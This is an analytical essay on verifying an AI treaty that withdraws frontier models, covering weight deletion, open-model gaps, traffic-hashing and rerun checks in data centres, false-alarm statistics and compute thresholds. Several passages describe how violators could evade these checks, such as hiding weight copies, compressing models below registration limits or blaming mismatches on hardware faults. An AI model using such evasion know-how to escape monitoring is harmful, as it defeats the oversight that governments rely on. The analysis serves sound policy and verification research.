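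If all this worked, inspectors could establish that a particular machine held almost nothing except their own data at a particular moment. That would be useful when a data centre switched from a withdrawn model to a permitted one. Inspectors still couldn't rule out a copy made the day before, or one on a machine they didn't know existed. Unknown machines are a problem for other methods of checking data centres too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a device for recording a cluster's traffic but leaves undeclared computers out of its scope.

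An unused copy is especially hard to find because a hard drive in a safe uses no power and sends no traffic. Cankaya's system deters cheating partly because a violator who runs forbidden work every day has to escape detection each time, whereas someone storing a copy has to hide it only once. Inspectors would get another chance to detect the copy only when someone loaded the model onto chips and ran it.

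### Why uranium is easier to account for

Arms controllers have argued for decades about whether to limit what states already have or only what they might make next. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Two years later, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a negotiating mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. India and most of the established nuclear powers want to ban only future production. Pakistan, which worries about India's stock, wants past production to count as well. It has blocked negotiations for years, and there is still no treaty.

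A ban on future production resembles a freeze, and a treaty that reduced existing stocks would resemble a rewind. The dispute over stocks is mostly about who would be left with an advantage, and it has persisted even though inspectors have a workable way to check how much material a state has made.

South Africa shows how well that method can work. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much uranium had gone in and how much product and waste should have come out. At first the figures for uranium-235 did not balance. After more work, the agency judged them consistent and found no sign that South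 Africa had held anything back. It still could not be completely certain, even though the government wanted to be believed and cooperated fully.

The inspectors could do this because enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating any, so whatever goes into the plant must end up in the product, the waste or the pipes. This kind of accounting can be off by a lot. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium, and that its books and its measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes. That is enough for 350 bombs at the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kilograms each. But the department knew the size of the discrepancy, and an inspector who knows that 2.5 per cent of a stock is in doubt can work out roughly what a cheater could do with it.

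Copying a file uses no raw material, leaves no waste and doesn't change the original. Training records can show that a company made a certain model, but not how many copies exist. Cankaya's suggested rules would help a little. Developers would register a cryptographic fingerprint of every checkpoint with an independent body during training, which would give inspectors a list of the versions that had existed. Inspectors still wouldn't know how many copies of each there were, and a treaty signed now would have to start with models that nobody had registered in this way.

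A small error also matters more with models than with uranium. A state that hides 1 per cent of its uranium can make about 1 per cent of the bombs, but a company that keeps one of 5,000 copies of a model still has the whole model and can replace the deleted copies at any time.

### Open models set a floor

All this assumes that the developer tried to keep the weights to itself. Once it has published them, checking whether it has deleted its own copy is pointless. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper about European data protection, treats the release of weights as irreversible, even if the developer shares them with only one known partner. Barnett is slightly more hopeful about sharing within a small group, since the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but he thinks verifying that they had succeeded would be extremely difficult.

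A rewind therefore cannot reduce the available capabilities below those of the best open model. As of December 2026, that model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download its 2.8 trillion weights from Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

How much a rewind can achieve depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, each estimated the gap for hacking alone. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

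| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

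The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that open models look better on questions their developers could have seen, so the three-month estimate may be too short. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. But the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for earlier open models.

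By Raschka's figures, the cut-offs that supporters of a rewind might choose would set lawful users back further than violators. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on that index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368. The first public closed model to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September. If the cut-off were the end of June, every closed model on the whitelist would score lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would be unlisted but already downloaded by people all over the world. A violator could start from that model and would be set back about three months. Moving the cut-off to the end of 2025 would set lawful users back another six months without setting the violator back any further.

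This gives negotiators a rough limit. If they care only about breakout time, they have little reason to go back beyond the level of the best open model. In December 2026, that would mean withdrawing Fable 5.2 and its closest rivals but not much else. Negotiators could go somewhat further back to limit hacking, where open models are further behind, but open models are already capable there too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could create working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

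Open models will also keep improving while governments negotiate. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the closed frontier. A company that expected to lose its best model under the treaty could publish the weights first, after which no government could withdraw the model. States that were serious about a rewind would probably have to agree to stop new open releases before negotiating the cut-off date.

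### What incomplete deletion still achieves

Smallpox is a useful comparison because the virus, like a model, can multiply from a single surviving sample. After doctors had eradicated the disease, countries reported destroying their stocks of the virus or sending them to approved laboratories. Eventually only two of these laboratories remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Nobody could verify every report. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom at a US government laboratory near Washington found six forgotten vials from about the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Even so, the incomplete destruction had made smallpox very hard to get for more than thirty years.

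Deleting a closed model could have a similar effect. Before the treaty, anyone with a credit card can use Claude Fable 5.2. Afterwards, perhaps a few governments or companies would have a secret copy. They couldn't sell access without customers finding out, and each employee they let use it would increase the chance of someone reporting it. Competitors could no longer distill the model. A small group that wanted help with a biological weapon would be limited to models that were still on the whitelist or free to download.

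Open models would be harder to find too. Download sites and cloud companies could remove Kimi K3.1 Pro within days, and law-abiding businesses would stop using it. People who had already saved the weights would still have them, but they would need enough chips to run a model that large and could not openly offer it to others.

The parties most likely to keep a secret copy are also the ones best able to use it. A small criminal group is unlikely to have stolen the weights of Fable 5.2, but a major government might have, and it could put thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers to work on them. Incomplete deletion therefore protects well against people who could do limited harm with the model, but poorly against a state that wanted to build a more dangerous one. It may even make matters worse if honest states delete their copies and a dishonest one does not.

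Negotiators could allow for this by using two breakout times. For most people and companies, they could count from the strongest model that is permitted or open. For a state that has its own frontier laboratory, or could steal from another's, they would have to count from the strongest model anyone has ever trained and set the limits on chips accordingly.

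## Can inspectors tell which model a data centre is running?

A hidden copy of a withdrawn model is harmless until someone runs it. Running a large model for many users takes thousands of chips, and under a treaty like the MIRI draft, most of those would be in registered data centres. If inspectors could confirm that these sites ran only whitelisted models, anyone with a secret copy would have to run it on unregistered chips.

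### Why a whitelist is harder to check than a ban on training

A freeze mainly requires inspectors to tell training from inference. The two look different even from outside the chips, because training involves far more traffic between chips. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used readings such as power use, memory use and temperature to classify work as training or inference. The inspector also classified models by size.

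Power readings can't distinguish two models with the same architecture. DeepSeek-R1 is a stronger, post-trained version of V3 with the same number of weights, so a rack of servers should draw about the same power running either. If a treaty permitted V3 and withdrew R1, inspectors with power meters could not tell whether an operator had complied.

Inspectors would have to examine the model's answers, which contain customers' private information, and compare them with the model's weights, which are the company's most valuable secret. American and Chinese inspectors would each be asking for weights from the other country's companies, such as Anthropic in the United States. A workable check has to use both the answers and the weights without showing either to the inspectors.

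### From network tap to verdict

Cankaya's working paper of June 2026 proposes a way to do this. The operator would divide a data centre into pods of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, each connected to the outside by monitored links only. The check then works as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, captures everything that enters or leaves the pod, including customers' requests and the model's answers.
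2. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the traffic would change the hash completely, but nobody can work back from the hash to the traffic.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a record of what the pod was doing.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator must supply the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the work, including which model it ran.
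5. Computers in a sealed environment inside the data centre check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the requests on the declared model and compare the results. They also check that the model is on the whitelist.
6. If everything matches, the only information that leaves is a confirmation for those hashes.

The operator doesn't know which hashes the verifier will pick, and it can't substitute other traffic afterwards because the hash would be different. The verifier can also recheck old traffic against its hashes with better software, as long as the operator has kept the traffic.

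Neither country would trust a computer built by the other. The sealed environment would therefore contain at least three systems with different hardware and software, one trusted by each country and one by a third party. It would release a result only if their outputs matched. The operator would also recompute the tap's hashes to check that the tap was sending out nothing but those hashes.

An operator that can't produce traffic to match a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault.

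### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software uses random numbers to choose among the most likely. A verifier can repeat these random choices if the operator records the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers, but the scores are harder to repeat.

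Chips round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

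These tiny differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. They can then change which token scores highest, and that may change all the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always took its top-scoring token.

A verifier can stop one difference from affecting the rest of the comparison by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and checking which token the model would have chosen at each position. This is also three to five times faster than generating the answer again, because the chips can work on all the positions at once.

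### Error rates in the tests

Karvonen and colleagues tried this method on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. When the verifier used the same seed as the operator, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. The researchers then altered the settings and measured how much text the method needed to detect the change, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For the two smaller models, it needed 100 to 500 tokens, about a page of text at most, to detect weights compressed to a quarter of their size. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

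For the largest model, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest runs came from a mixture of chip types. It could reliably detect them when the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, so a treaty's verifiers would want matching equipment.

None of these tests swapped one model for another, which is what a whitelist check must detect. A swap should usually be easier to notice than a slight alteration, because a slightly altered model often still agrees with the original on more than 95 per cent of tokens, and an unrelated one would agree much less. A permitted model that someone has post-trained a little would be harder to detect, and the results don't show how much text a verifier would need to tell it from the original.

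*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to detect someone smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre inside its answers. For a model with 30 billion weights, the paper estimates that the check would lengthen such a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. This assumes that the logs are trustworthy and that the thief can't predict which samples will be checked. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in the abstract and as 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions.

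The difference matters because this check tests one token at a time and a typical answer has about 600. If errors were independent, the check would flag about 6 per cent of honest answers at an error rate of 0.01 per cent per token, and nearly all of them at 1 per cent.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured mismatches in honest traffic from four open models. Between 0.40 and 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, but 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm that a single suspicious token could trigger went off on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers.

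Their own test pools evidence across answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches that rounding doesn't easily explain, and raises an alarm only if such mismatches keep appearing more often than that. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest streams resampled from each model's data. The guarantee on false alarms holds only while the operator's requests, model and software resemble those in the calibration data, so a software update might require a new calibration.

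### How many answers to check

A verifier can't rerun every answer, but rerunning a random sample is enough. Suppose a share p of the answers came from a withdrawn model, and a rerun always exposes them. Each randomly chosen answer is legitimate with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all legitimate with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one illicit answer is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

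| Answers checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are illicit | Chance of a catch if 0.01% are illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.99% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.99% | 95% |

For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier needs to check about 3/p answers. The total number of answers doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips serve about 17 billion requests a day, so 30,000 checks would cover fewer than one request in 500,000.

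If all requests take about the same work, an illicit share of 0.01 per cent amounts to twenty of those 200,000 chips, roughly what it takes to run one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3. A share of 1 per cent would be a hundred copies. Inspectors worried about mass use of a withdrawn model would need only 300 checks, but to find one copy that was helping a small research team they would need 30,000. If they spread these out at 3,000 a day, they would have a 26 per cent chance of finding a copy in constant use on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within ten days.

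Rerunning requests takes a modest amount of computing power. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Rerunning 3,200 requests of average length would take about three ordinary server processors a full day, or about thirty if the software that imitates AI chips makes the work ten times slower. Ten times as many requests would need ten times as many processors.

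### What false alarms do to the numbers

Suppose that the rerun also flags 1 per cent of honest answers. A verifier who checks 30,000 answers from an honest operator will get about 300 false alarms. If 0.01 per cent of the answers are illicit, the verifier will get about 303 flags. The count varies by about 17 in either direction by chance, so the verifier cannot tell whether the three extra flags come from illicit answers.

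The verifier can compensate by checking more answers and comparing the number of alarms with the number an honest operator would produce. The following figures are for a 95 per cent chance of catching a violator and at most a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest operator.

| Honest answers flagged | Checks needed if 1% are illicit | Checks needed if 0.01% are illicit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30,000 |
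| 0.01% | 300 | About 170,000 |
| 1% | About 1,700 | About 11 million |

Even 11 million checks would cover less than a thousandth of the daily requests in Cankaya's example. The bigger difficulty is that the verifier would have to know the false-alarm rate almost perfectly. If the true rate were 1.01 per cent and the verifier believed it was 1 per cent, an honest operator would look the same as one running a withdrawn model. A test that weighs how suspicious each answer is should need fewer checks than simple counting, but it would still have to be well calibrated. Inspectors could therefore use imperfect reruns to look for a hundred copies, but to find a single copy they would need a check with hardly any false alarms.

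### Recording enough for an exact match

Cankaya argues that such a check is possible because the rounding isn't really random. In tests on Nvidia chips with standard software, repeated runs matched to the last bit when five things stayed the same: the chip type, the exact weights, how the software divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. The operator could record all five. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model tested whose results varied, which Cankaya traced to how the software handled its compressed weights.

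With these records, the verifier can check whether a rerun matches exactly. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier would not need the same hardware. In one test, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values.

Karvonen and colleagues think exact matches are rarely achievable because providers use many kinds of chips and custom software. But they are considering customers who check a company that has no duty to record anything. A treaty could impose that duty, so Cankaya's approach is more realistic between governments than on the open market.

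The evidence for it still comes from small models. The program imitates a model with 4 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 700 times as many. It also doesn't yet handle "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. All the tests used Nvidia chips, but a treaty would also have to cover Google's and Huawei's.

### Disputed results and sites without taps

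If one of 30,000 exact checks produces a mismatch, the operator may blame a faulty chip, and could be right, since even a cosmic ray can flip a bit. Cankaya points out that operators will fear detection less if they can always blame a malfunction, but that a treaty will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. The parties would have to learn the system's usual faults in advance and agree on stages of investigation, each requiring the operator to disclose more. Cankaya leaves those stages for others to work out. An obvious first stage is to check many more answers from the same pod, because a random fault is unlikely to recur, while a withdrawn model in regular use would produce more mismatches.

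All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat declared and undeclared computing as separate problems, and a tap does nothing about undeclared computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably do better. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

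Military data centres are another gap. Governments may want to exempt them, because the recorded traffic would include military secrets. Under a freeze, negotiators could narrow this gap by exempting only sites too small for a large training run. That wouldn't work under a rewind, since a few racks in an exempt building are enough to run a withdrawn model.

For sites that inspectors can't enter, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal people.

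### What exists and what is still a design

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to build or stress-test many of the verification technologies. They expected that violators could get around the technical layers of verification until there was substantial progress. As of June 2026, Cankaya's system had been designed but not built, though some of its parts exist.

| Part | What exists | What is still needed |
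|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, in use at the Frankfurt stock exchange among other places | A version that has survived attacks by expert testers and that rival states would accept |
| Filters that remove hidden signals from traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
| Sealed environment | Systems for inspecting nuclear warheads that reveal only a yes or no | A working version for AI |
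| Statistical reruns | Open-source software and tests on models with up to 32 billion weights | Tests on frontier models and on swaps between related models |
| Exact reruns | An emulator for a model with 4 billion weights | Support for mixture-of-experts models and other makers' chips |

Cankaya hopes that cryptography will eventually replace the sealed environment. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. For a model with 13 billion weights, one proof takes about 13 minutes on a single AI chip. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that the illicit share was below 0.028 per cent. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so their results don't exactly match the rounded ones from the chips.

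Cankaya wants a system that operators could install in weeks or months for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has shown that the design can meet these goals. One basic unknown is how much of a real AI data centre's outgoing traffic inspectors could explain by rerunning the declared work.

### Inference-only data centres and switched-off chips

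A treaty signed before these tools were ready would need cruder methods, such as refitting data centres for inference only. In July 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a project on interconnect limits, a way of verifying that chips are not being used to train models. An operator could keep fast links within small groups of chips and allow only slow links between groups. Customers would notice little difference, but a training run spread over many groups would become impractically slow. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on the speed of links between chips.

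Inference-only refits suit a freeze much better than a rewind. A group of chips big enough to run a permitted model can also run a withdrawn one of the same size, even if its links to other groups are slow. The refit also wouldn't prevent all post-training. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a group of 256 H100s with fast links could reach their post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in less than five days.

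The remaining option is the MIRI draft's fallback, in which any chips whose use inspectors can't verify are switched off and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutting down a whole site a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut power to all its chips from one point.

A freeze could leave inference-only data centres running and switch off the rest. A rewind that began before inspectors could identify models would have to switch off almost every large site, or trust operators to run only what they declared. Governments could make the shutdown less severe by first allowing the few sites with working taps and sealed environments to run, then turning on more chips as they installed more of this equipment.

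## How a lower frontier moves the treaty's other thresholds

Inspectors do not visit clusters that are too small to register, which under the MIRI draft means those of up to 16 H100-equivalents. This limit is meant to make forbidden training very slow. After a rewind, it would also have to stop people from running withdrawn models they have kept, which they can do on a small cluster without training anything. The limits on training and post-training may have to be lowered as well, since withdrawing a model achieves little if people can legally build its equal.

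Barnett comes closest to describing how these limits depend on one another. He points out that better algorithms force governments to lower the training ceiling and monitor smaller clusters, but he does not work out how withdrawing a model would affect either limit. The estimates below are inferred from published numbers, mostly those in the MIRI draft.

### From a training ceiling to a cluster limit

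Let C be the amount of training computation that a treaty wants to keep out of reach, and T the time a violator should need to get there. Let r be the number of useful operations that one chip performs per second, and N the number of chips in the largest cluster that nobody monitors. In time T, that cluster performs N × r × T operations. If algorithms have become k times as efficient, the violator needs only C/k. Setting the two amounts equal gives:

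N = C / (k × r × T)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. With C at 10²⁴ FLOP, T at 730 days and k at 1, the formula gives 16 chips, the limit in the draft. MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it, so someone might notice it. Setting k at 1 assumes that the treaty's ban on research works perfectly.

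| Case | Largest unmonitored cluster if T stays at 730 days | Time needed if the limit stays at 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| C = 10²⁴ FLOP, no better algorithms | 16 chips | 730 days |
| C = 10²³ FLOP, no better algorithms | 1.6 chips | 73 days |
| C = 10²⁴ FLOP, algorithms ten times better | 1.6 chips | 73 days |
| C = 10²³ FLOP, algorithms ten times better | 0.16 chips | 7 days |

Lowering the training ceiling tenfold has the same effect on the cluster limit as a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The draft already has one such lower limit, 10²³ FLOP for post-training. To enforce it as effectively as the training ceiling, governments would have to register every cluster of two or more H100s.

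A commenter on the draft thought that even a limit of 16 chips was too strict. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the commenter calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match one. The commenter thought 50 years would be long enough, even after algorithms became ten times better, which gave a limit of about 64 chips. The drafting team replied that most of the disagreement came from the commenter's use of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold instead of 10²⁴. It also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast and would have halved the commenter's limit.

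The formula accounts for the whole difference. The commenter's C is 500 times the draft's and the assumed chip speed is half, which together raise N by a factor of 1,000. Algorithms that are ten times better and a wait that is 25 times as long together lower N by a factor of 250. The commenter's limit is therefore four times the draft's.

The commenter chose the larger C because training runs at the time had not caused a catastrophe. Someone who wants a freeze can accept that reasoning, but someone who wants to withdraw the newest models because they are dangerous has to start from a smaller C.

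### How fast algorithms improve

The value of k matters as much as C, and estimates of how fast it grows differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3× or 4× a year, including a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× a year in recent data, and gives an overall forecast of 20× for the following year, with a range of 2× to 200×.

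The threefold figure MIRI used for its treaty comes from data on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The newer MIRI analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it identifies the models that reached that level with the least computation up to that time, then measures how quickly the minimum fell. The estimates for individual levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which shows how little data each is based on.

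In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Recalculating without them lowered the higher estimate from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the lower one at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned recent models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference, which this method doesn't count.

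The analysis measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the cost of reaching a known capability level falls. This is the right measure for a rewind because anyone rebuilding a withdrawn model is aiming for a level that others have already reached. Catch-up tends to be fast partly because stronger models can write training data for weaker ones, and partly because others know it can be done once one company has succeeded. A rewind takes away much of the help from stronger models, but people will still know what is possible.

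Epoch AI discusses the possibility that improvements pay off mainly in large training runs, in which case a treaty that caps the size of runs would slow progress by capping much of the gain. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same research implies that efficiency improves only 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

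### Why a short rewind leaves the training ceiling alone

Whether the ceiling C has to fall with the permitted frontier depends on why governments are rewinding. If they only want a longer breakout time, the dangerous level has not changed and C can stay where it is. If they think the withdrawn models are themselves dangerous, or want no new model to surpass the permitted ones, C must be low enough to keep people from training anything as good as a withdrawn model.

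Even in those cases, the MIRI ceiling is only one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the commenter gave for the largest runs. A rewind narrows this gap, because older models gained less capability from each training operation. Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training computation. If the largest runs stay the same size, the gap shrinks only as fast as algorithms improve.

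| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gap between the permitted frontier and the ceiling after a nine-month rewind | Rewind that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 220-fold | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 89-fold | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 53-fold | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 23-fold | 1.5 years |

After a nine-month rewind, the best permitted models would still be well ahead of anything a developer could legally train from scratch, even at the fastest of these rates. Growth in the size of training runs would close the gap sooner, so the times in the last column are probably too long for the slower rates.

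Stop AI proposes a very deep rewind, which would take the frontier back more than three and a half years, to before GPT-4. With a tenfold gain a year, a new run at the MIRI ceiling would easily beat every model left on such a whitelist. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the ceiling at least tenfold, which would reduce the cluster limit to about two chips.

For a rewind of less than a year, the rules for models that already exist matter most. Retraining is a lesser worry because, with today's algorithms, 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

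### Withdrawn models below the registration limit

MIRI added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to hinder training spread over many small sites. The limit would also catch some people running withdrawn models, but only if the models are large enough.

A model with one terabyte of weights, Barnett's figure for the top open models, fits within the limit and leaves 280 gigabytes for requests in progress. Some newer models are too big. The table below compares the current limit with a limit of eight H100s (640 gigabytes), which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision.

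| Model | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Must register at 1,280 GB | Must register at 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| A one-terabyte model | 1,000 GB | 13 | No | Yes |
| The same model compressed to half | 500 GB | 7 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at one byte per weight | 117 GB | 2 | No | No |

The limit therefore has to be below the size of the smallest version of a withdrawn model that is still worth worrying about. Nobody outside the companies knows that size for the leading closed models, and it changes as compression improves. Someone who shrank Kimi K3 by a little more than a fifth could run it without registering. The rule also counts only the memory on AI chips, so an operator willing to accept slower answers could keep part of a model in ordinary server memory.

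Sixteen chips would answer 1.4 million requests a day at the rate per chip in Cankaya's example of a large data centre. A small cluster would probably be less efficient, but even a tenth of that output would keep a research team busy.

This problem doesn't arise under a freeze, because the owner of the small cluster may lawfully run any existing model, so the registration limit only has to make training slow. Under a rewind, the limit must also make it hard to run the existing models that are prohibited, and the number of chips needed to train a model is irrelevant to how many are needed to run it.

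All this matters only if someone outside the registered data centres still has the weights. Many people have the weights of open models, and a few might have those of closed ones.

### Getting more out of a permitted model

Someone who has given up the withdrawn models can still try to get similar results from an older one, most simply by letting it work longer. Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better when allowed more steps. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that increasing the computation used at inference, when a model is running, could undermine limits based on training computation. *The Inference Gap* likewise argues that developers could train below a threshold and reach frontier-level ability by using more computation at inference.

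Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this on public benchmark results. A model trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 25 times as much inference to get the same score. The study's token counts suggest that the weaker model needs somewhat less extra inference than that. On a set of hard science questions, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,300 that a 10²⁵ FLOP model needed to reach the same score.

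If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a nine-month rewind is equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 5.6. By the 25-fold estimate, users could make up for the rewind with about 11 times as much inference. A company with spare chips might use that much for an important task, though not for routine work.

In every period that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores levelled off once models had used a certain number of tokens. Smaller models also gained least from extra inference on harder problems. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Extra inference would therefore help an old model least with long, difficult work such as AI research, which is what most supporters of a rewind want to slow down.

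The MIRI draft does not limit how much inference a registered data centre may do with a permitted model. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes such a limit in its appendixes, but it is very high at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the theoretical speed of about 100,000 H100s. A treaty that rewound the frontier would have more reason than one that froze it to adopt a lower limit.

### Post-training and distillation as routes back

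Post-training can make a more lasting improvement, as it did when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1. Another gain that large is unlikely, because much of R1's gain came from teaching the model to reason at length, which today's models already do. Scher and colleagues worry, though, that someone will find a much better way to use a small amount of fine-tuning, perhaps with little warning.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit on post-training from 10²³ to 10²² FLOP. Companies in registered data centres would have to comply. But 16 H100s can reach the lower limit in about a week. On unregistered clusters, the change would therefore mostly create violations that nobody could detect.

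Distillation saves even more computation because the student model learns from a teacher model that is already trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and took 3 per cent of the computation used to train the teacher.

A rewind stops the withdrawn models from producing new answers, but it doesn't remove the answers people have already saved. Companies have been collecting the outputs of leading models for years, and a billion words of text take up about six gigabytes. Someone could train a new model on such a collection long after the last copy of the original model was gone.

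The MIRI draft counts only the operations that adjust a model's weights, so a developer could use an enormous amount of computation to generate training data without any of it counting towards the ceiling. Aguirre's stricter rule adds the computation used to train a teacher model to that used to train its student. A small model trained on Claude Fable 5.2's answers would therefore count as using more computation than Fable 5.2 itself. The rule also adds the computation behind an existing model to that of any fine-tuned version, which removes the need for a separate limit on post-training.

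This would close the gap in principle, but it would be hard to apply. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, and Aguirre wants officials to assume that a computation contributed unless there is clear reason to think otherwise. A strict reading of that rule could put almost any model trained on recent web pages over the limit. Negotiators would probably have to restrict the rule to deliberate distillation, and inspectors would have to determine from the training data whether a developer had done it.

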